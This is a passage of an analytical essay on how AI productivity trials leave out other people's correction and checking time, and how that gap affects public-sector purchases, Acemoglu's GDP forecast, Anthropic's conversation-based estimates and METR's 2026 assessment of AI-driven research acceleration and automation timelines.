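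But quoting a trial doesn't show that it caused the purchase, because officials who have already decided to buy also need figures to defend the decision. Two months after HMRC's rollout began, its chief digital officer said the department was still in the early stages of monitoring the gains, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI use helps UK tax authority recover about £8 billion annually* (2025). Officials also expressed ambitions that don't depend on how many minutes a trial found AI saved. HMRC's head of AI later spoke of becoming "the most AI-enabled tax authority on the planet", according to Horton's *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (2026), and Crawford called AI "a global arms race" in which Ontario needed to lead.

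Staff demand also affects decisions to adopt. Ontario's doctors had long asked for help with paperwork, according to CJME. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 77% of users were extremely interested in keeping their licences, up from the 50% who had been extremely interested in getting one. An employer might reasonably buy a tool to keep staff happy even if it saved no time.

Refusing to buy a tool also doesn't stop people from using AI. Between April and August 2025, Ontario's approved chatbot accounted for only 6% of government employees' use of generative AI websites. In September 2024, before the province had approved any scribes, an unapproved transcription tool recorded a hospital meeting about patients and sent the notes to current and former staff, breaching the patients' privacy. A fair assessment of approved scribes should therefore compare them with what doctors would otherwise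 use, which may be a worse scribe.

A direct test would show purchasing officials how much time users saved in a trial, and show a random half of them how long colleagues spent on corrections as well. If both groups made the same choices, the missing outcome would not have affected the decision. These purchases provide no such comparison, and officials do much of their reasoning in private. When a member of parliament asked about government contracts with Microsoft, a minister answered that departments typically assess value for money through internal processes (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025)). Some departments may have considered correction time without publishing it.

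### How large must a missing cost be?

An official who relied only on trial results might make the same choice with fuller data. Suppose a licence costs £20 a month and an hour of staff time is worth £20 (both invented figures). The licence pays for itself if it saves one hour a month. HMRC's estimate of an hour saved each week comes to about 4.3 hours a month, so the department should cancel only if colleagues spend more than about 3.3 hours a month on extra corrections.

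This margin depends on what people do with the time they save. If only a quarter of that time goes into useful work, the benefit is about 65 minutes a month, and roughly five minutes of extra corrections would reverse the decision. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade used the time for training or a lunchtime walk. That may be good for them and eventually for the department, but an employer can't count it as finished work. For a cheap tool like this, finding out how people use the saved time could matter as much as measuring corrections.

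### Costs that the buyer never sees

Employers can also notice that a tool is causing trouble without a published trial. If a team spends every Friday afternoon repairing AI-written reports, somebody will probably complain, and the manager can let the licences lapse. Klarna, for example, scaled back its customer-service AI. When the harms stay inside an organisation, leaving them out of a trial may only delay the right decision by a few months.

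This is a strong reply, but it holds only if someone notices the harm and connects it with the tool. Forty readers who each lose 15 seconds on an unclear memo are unlikely to complain. A manager may also see only one team's budget, while another team fixes the problems.

The reply is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a clinic pays $100 a month for a scribe and saves $1,000 of a doctor's time. If errors in the notes cost the clinic's own staff $1,200, the clinic loses $300 a month and has a good reason to stop. If the same $1,200 falls on patients and a hospital across town, the clinic still gains $900 a month and will keep renewing, although the clinic, patients and hospital together lose $300. Years of experience won't correct this mistake, because the clinic's accounts will show a gain every month, and any extra billing will increase it.

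Tribunals and insurers can sometimes make an organisation bear the costs its AI tool imposes on others. A tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong answer, and American insurers have cut payments for some visits. But the injured person has to discover the error and trace it to the organisation that used the tool, which is hard for a patient whose symptom is missing from a note.

As a public buyer, Ontario's government should have more reason to care about mistakes, because it also pays for much of the treatment patients need after them. Yet its purchasing agency gave almost eight times as many points for a vendor's presence in the province as for the accuracy of the tool's notes. Supporting local companies can be a legitimate aim, but it doesn't protect patients from inaccurate notes.

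After the audit, Supply Ontario agreed that for future purchases it would require bias test results, consider live demonstrations, and study whether AI scribes could make doctors confirm that they had checked each note. For the scribes doctors can already buy, it said the contracts now require a yearly security report.

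## Do forecasts of AI's effects inherit the gaps?

An economist forecasting an AI tool's effect on a whole country has to rely on other people's measurements, whereas an employer who buys the tool can watch how it works out. The most convenient measurement is often the time that users saved in a trial. If the trial left out the time other people spent reading what those users produced, the forecast leaves it out for every office in the country.

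### How a writing experiment became a GDP forecast

One of the best-known cautious forecasts comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It concerns total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. Acemoglu's formula has two inputs:

gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

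With his figures, the gain is 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66%. That is the total for ten years, not the gain per year.

The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* traces the 4.6% to two earlier studies. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated that automation would be cost-effective for 23% of those tasks. The 23% is weak support for a forecast about chatbots, because Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images.

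Acemoglu bases his estimate of the cost saving on two trials. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, ChatGPT cut the time by 40%, and an early version of the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gain of 14%. He reduces the average, 27%, to a cost saving of 14.4% because labour makes up only a little over half the cost of the affected tasks.

About three-quarters of the combined saving therefore comes from an experiment that did not time readers or require careful fact-checking. If checking and rereading used up a third of the time saved on writing, and the customer-support figure is right, the average saving on labour would fall by about a quarter, from 27% to about 20%. The table shows how this and some other changes would affect the forecast.

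| Change | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Other people's corrections absorb a quarter of the saving | 4.6% | 10.8% | 0.50% |
| Unmeasured benefits add a quarter | 4.6% | 18.0% | 0.83% |
| AI affects half as many tasks | 2.3% | 14.4% | 0.33% |
| AI affects twice as many tasks | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| AI affects every exposed task | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |

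Missing outcomes could plausibly raise or lower the forecast by a quarter, but uncertainty about the share of tasks AI affects could change it much more. That share also depends on how exposure is defined. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which uses Acemoglu's formula with newer inputs, counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Changing that threshold would change the forecast without any new evidence about how much AI saves.

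The two inputs aren't fully independent. If employers notice that corrections reduce the saving, they will use AI for fewer tasks, and the gain will shrink by more than a quarter.

Acemoglu himself lowers his forecast to about 0.53% to allow for harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, on which AI may save less. The early trials mostly involved tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Losing a quarter of the saving to corrections would have a similar effect on the forecast, but for a different reason, so both reductions could apply.

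He also considers new tasks that make money by harming people, such as designing software to manipulate users. His illustration draws on a study of social media by Bursztyn and colleagues (2023). Students wanted about $53 to leave a platform for four weeks by themselves, but would have paid about $19 for everyone to leave, including them. If products like that added 2% to GDP, the harm would be worth about 0.72% of GDP:

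2% × 19/53 ≈ 0.72%

GDP would go up while people became worse off. This calculation is about harmful new products, so it doesn't include mistakes in existing work, such as a symptom missing from a clinical note.

Official statistics will eventually reflect some of the effects that the trials left out. If forty people each spend longer reading a confusing memo, their employers get less output for the same wages, and measured productivity falls. Harm to patients may not appear in the same way, because GDP doesn't count pain, and the extra treatment raises GDP.

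### Estimating time from 100,000 chats

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a much higher estimate based on real use in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*. Its researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI saved about 80% of the time.

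The researchers then weighted each kind of task by its share of American wages and assumed that every employer would adopt AI within ten years. They counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations. They estimated that AI would raise labour productivity by 1.8% a year, which would roughly double recent growth. It would raise total factor productivity by about 1.1% a year, or 11% over a decade, around 17 times Acemoglu's figure.

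Anthropic acknowledges that the estimate leaves out work outside the chat, including checking the answer and refining it into a finished product. Anthropic's instructions told Claude to allow for time spent reviewing answers and some directly relevant work elsewhere, but Claude could only guess at anything the conversation didn't contain. The instructions covered only the user's time, so the estimate would leave out any time a colleague later spent correcting the result.

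The researchers tested how well Claude could estimate the length of 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. Its estimates correlated at 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is fairly good, since Claude had only a title and a description. But the test concerned how long software tasks take, so it provides little evidence about how long people spend checking a chatbot's answer.

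Hidden checking time has a large effect here because of how the researchers calculated the gain on a task:

gain = ln(time without AI / time with AI)

An 80% saving cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes, so the gain is ln(5), or 1.61, where ln is the natural logarithm. If people spend another 18 minutes checking the answer, the total rises to 36 minutes and the gain drops to 0.92. Those 18 minutes are a quarter of the 72 minutes saved, but they remove 43% of the gain. The table applies the same change to every task.

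| Time per task with AI | Time saving | Increase in labour productivity per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 minutes, if other benefits are worth 9 minutes | 90% | 2.6% |
| 18 minutes, as estimated | 80% | 1.8% |
| 36 minutes, with 18 minutes of extra checking | 60% | 1.0% |

This forecast also depends more heavily on the saving per task than Acemoglu's. The 1.8% implies that the tasks in the conversations make up roughly 11% of labour costs, a little over twice Acemoglu's 4.6%. Most of the gap between the two forecasts therefore comes from their estimates of how much AI saves on each task, which the missing checking time affects.

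Anthropic compares its 80% figure with savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14% in randomised trials, and with one trial that found a slowdown. It suggests that its figure may be higher because it leaves out work done outside the chat, or because the trials tested older models. Both could be true. The figure may also be higher because people choose which tasks to bring to a chatbot, presumably those where they expect it to help.

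Anthropic lowered its forecast in 2026. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity* gives the revised increase as about 1.0 percentage point a year, down from 1.8. According to *Anthropic Economic Index*, a summary of the company's later report, an analysis of 2 million conversations found that the raw figures overstate the gains because AI doesn't always complete the task. Complex tasks had larger speed-ups but also failed more often.

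That happens to equal the figure with 18 minutes of extra checking. Subtracting both in full would be wrong, because people often discover a failure by checking. A success rate still doesn't include the harm from failures that nobody notices until later. If a user asks for a contract and gets one with a missing clause, the user loses perhaps an hour of saved drafting time, while the eventual dispute could take weeks.

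These forecasts also leave out some of the largest possible benefits. Anthropic's estimate assumes that AI stays as capable as it was in late 2025 and excludes any effect on the pace of scientific discovery. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's overall economic effects but leaves out the channels that matter most. If AI speeds up research substantially, the effect could easily exceed every adjustment for correction time in this section.

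### Measuring a whole laboratory

That kind of speed-up would matter most in AI research, because better AI could help build still better AI. From August to October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Over eleven weeks, METR staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's results. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

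| Basis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

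The pace of a whole laboratory is a better outcome to measure than the time saved on a task, because it already reflects the time the company's employees spend correcting AI's work. If Anthropic's researchers spent half their week repairing AI-written code, its models would presumably improve more slowly, and the index would rise more slowly too.

The index is still a proxy, and it covers well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Harm to outsiders, such as damage from a model released too quickly, doesn't lower the index.

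Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. The conclusion may still be right, and METR's staff saw more than the public did. But readers who doubt the estimate of 2 can check it against little except the index, which supports anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling.

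The difference matters for Anthropic's safety rules as well as for forecasts. One threshold in those rules applies when the company observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed this threshold, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). METR agreed in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the pace were 1.4 times the old one, the case that the threshold had been crossed would be much weaker.

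### Faster work or more valuable work?

A survey is a much cheaper way to estimate a speed-up, but the estimate depends heavily on the wording. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said that AI made their work 3 times as fast. METR also asked, in three ways, how much more *valuable* their work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

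The speedup from AI and the increase in value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Suppose the dashboard takes one hour with AI and would have taken ten without it, but the researcher considers it worth only two hours of work. The researcher worked ten times as fast but produced only twice as much value. Counting nine hours saved would overstate the benefit by eight hours, because the researcher wouldn't have spent ten hours on the dashboard without AI.

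A question about speed may also miss most of the benefit if AI lets a biologist run an analysis they previously lacked the skill to do.

For a forecast, value is closer than speed to what matters, but it is harder to judge. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even their own speed. METR's employees, who know about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

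Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. All the answers come from users, who may not know how much checking they leave to colleagues. METR recommends also asking managers or productivity researchers, who could help with this problem if they know where the checking happens.

In May 2026, METR (2026) applied similar standards to a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing and people's general difficulty with such questions.

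### Turning a speed-up into a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when AI will be able to take over AI research. The forecast depends heavily on how much AI already helps. When the group updated its model in December 2025, it predicted fully automated coding three to five years later than it had before. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of that change to assuming smaller research speed-ups before full automation.

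By August 2026, coding uplift had become the group's preferred basis for the forecast. Uplift is how much faster engineers at AI companies work with AI, so an uplift of 1.5 means they do a day and a half's work in a day. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) subtract 1 from uplift to get the extra work, estimate how long that extra work takes to double, and extend the trend until it reaches the level they associate with full automation.

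METR's survey shows how an error in estimated uplift would affect a forecast's date, although METR bases its own forecast on engineers at AI companies, not on this survey. The median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The extra value (the multiplier minus 1) rose from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, doubling about every 7 months. At the rate expected for the second year, from 1 to 1.5, it would take about 20 months to double.

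Suppose full automation arrives at an uplift of 17, a number chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. The extra work then has to grow from 1 to 16, which takes four doublings. That happens in mid-2028 at the earlier rate and around the beginning of 2033 at the rate respondents expected.

If corrections instead absorb half of the extra work at every date, reaching the forecast level takes one more doubling, which adds 7 months at the faster rate. A fixed proportion of unmeasured correction work therefore has little effect on this kind of forecast. Correction work that grows faster than output would have a much larger effect, because it would slow the trend.

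In November, METR's assessment led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their forecast substantially. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) concluded that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even the most aggressive version of their model had previously given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then.

All the forecasters now expect automated researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define an automated researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on the change in their forecasts.

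The 1.7 figure depends on the size of the acceleration and the share due to AI. A simple calculation multiplies the extra pace (0.9 in the main index estimate) by AI's share (80%, by METR's guess). The result is 1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 1.7.

| Overall pace | Share of the increase due to AI | Speed-up due to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 times | 80% | 1.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 50% | 1.5 times |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.3 times |
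| 1.4 times | 50% | 1.2 times |

The lower share is based on an argument in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that extra computing power separately brings AI's share below 50%. METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle the question, because experiments use computing power too. But Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, and if AI makes the extra experiments worth running, some of their effect should arguably count toward AI's share.

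Besides relying on METR, Lifland and colleagues extended the trend in self-reported uplift, which gave a date of mid-2028, though they warn that people may exaggerate their gains. They also extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does, which gave late 2027. Similar dates from several methods are more convincing than a date from one, but these methods aren't fully independent, since much of the data comes from the same company and some of it from surveys of its staff.

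### Old trials and new bottlenecks

Savings on individual tasks can overstate the gain in a company's final output. Demirer and colleagues found that large increases in code led to smaller increases in software releases. Research may have similar bottlenecks. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, argues that more code need not bring an equal increase in research. If a researcher spends half the week on non-coding work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding can at most double their output.

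Cotra applies the same reasoning in reverse. If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, finding better methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that researchers are sped up around 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

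Those two numbers agree, but both are rough, and METR has explained why such self-reports are unreliable. If the numbers are right, a forecaster who took "12 times" as the pace of progress would be wrong by a factor of six, a far bigger error than leaving out a quarter of the saving.

Forecasts based on trials can also be too low, because trials take time and AI keeps improving. The saving Acemoglu uses comes from studies of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments used data from 2024 or earlier, before AI could do much work by itself. Cautious forecasts for 2026 were also too low. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

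In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) thinks a doubling of progress rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because extra labour has already had a large effect without a matching acceleration in computing power. He now expects AI research to be automated sooner than he did before. But he still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow progress later, and he is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating.

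Better tools could make unmeasured checking more or less important. In the earlier example, a 90-minute task took 18 minutes in the chat and 18 minutes of checking that nobody recorded. If a new model cuts the chat to 2 minutes, a study based on chats alone will report a saving of 98%, however long the checking takes. If people still need 18 minutes to check the answer, the true saving is 78%, and checking makes up nine-tenths of the remaining work. If the model has become reliable enough that checking takes only a minute, the true saving is 97%.
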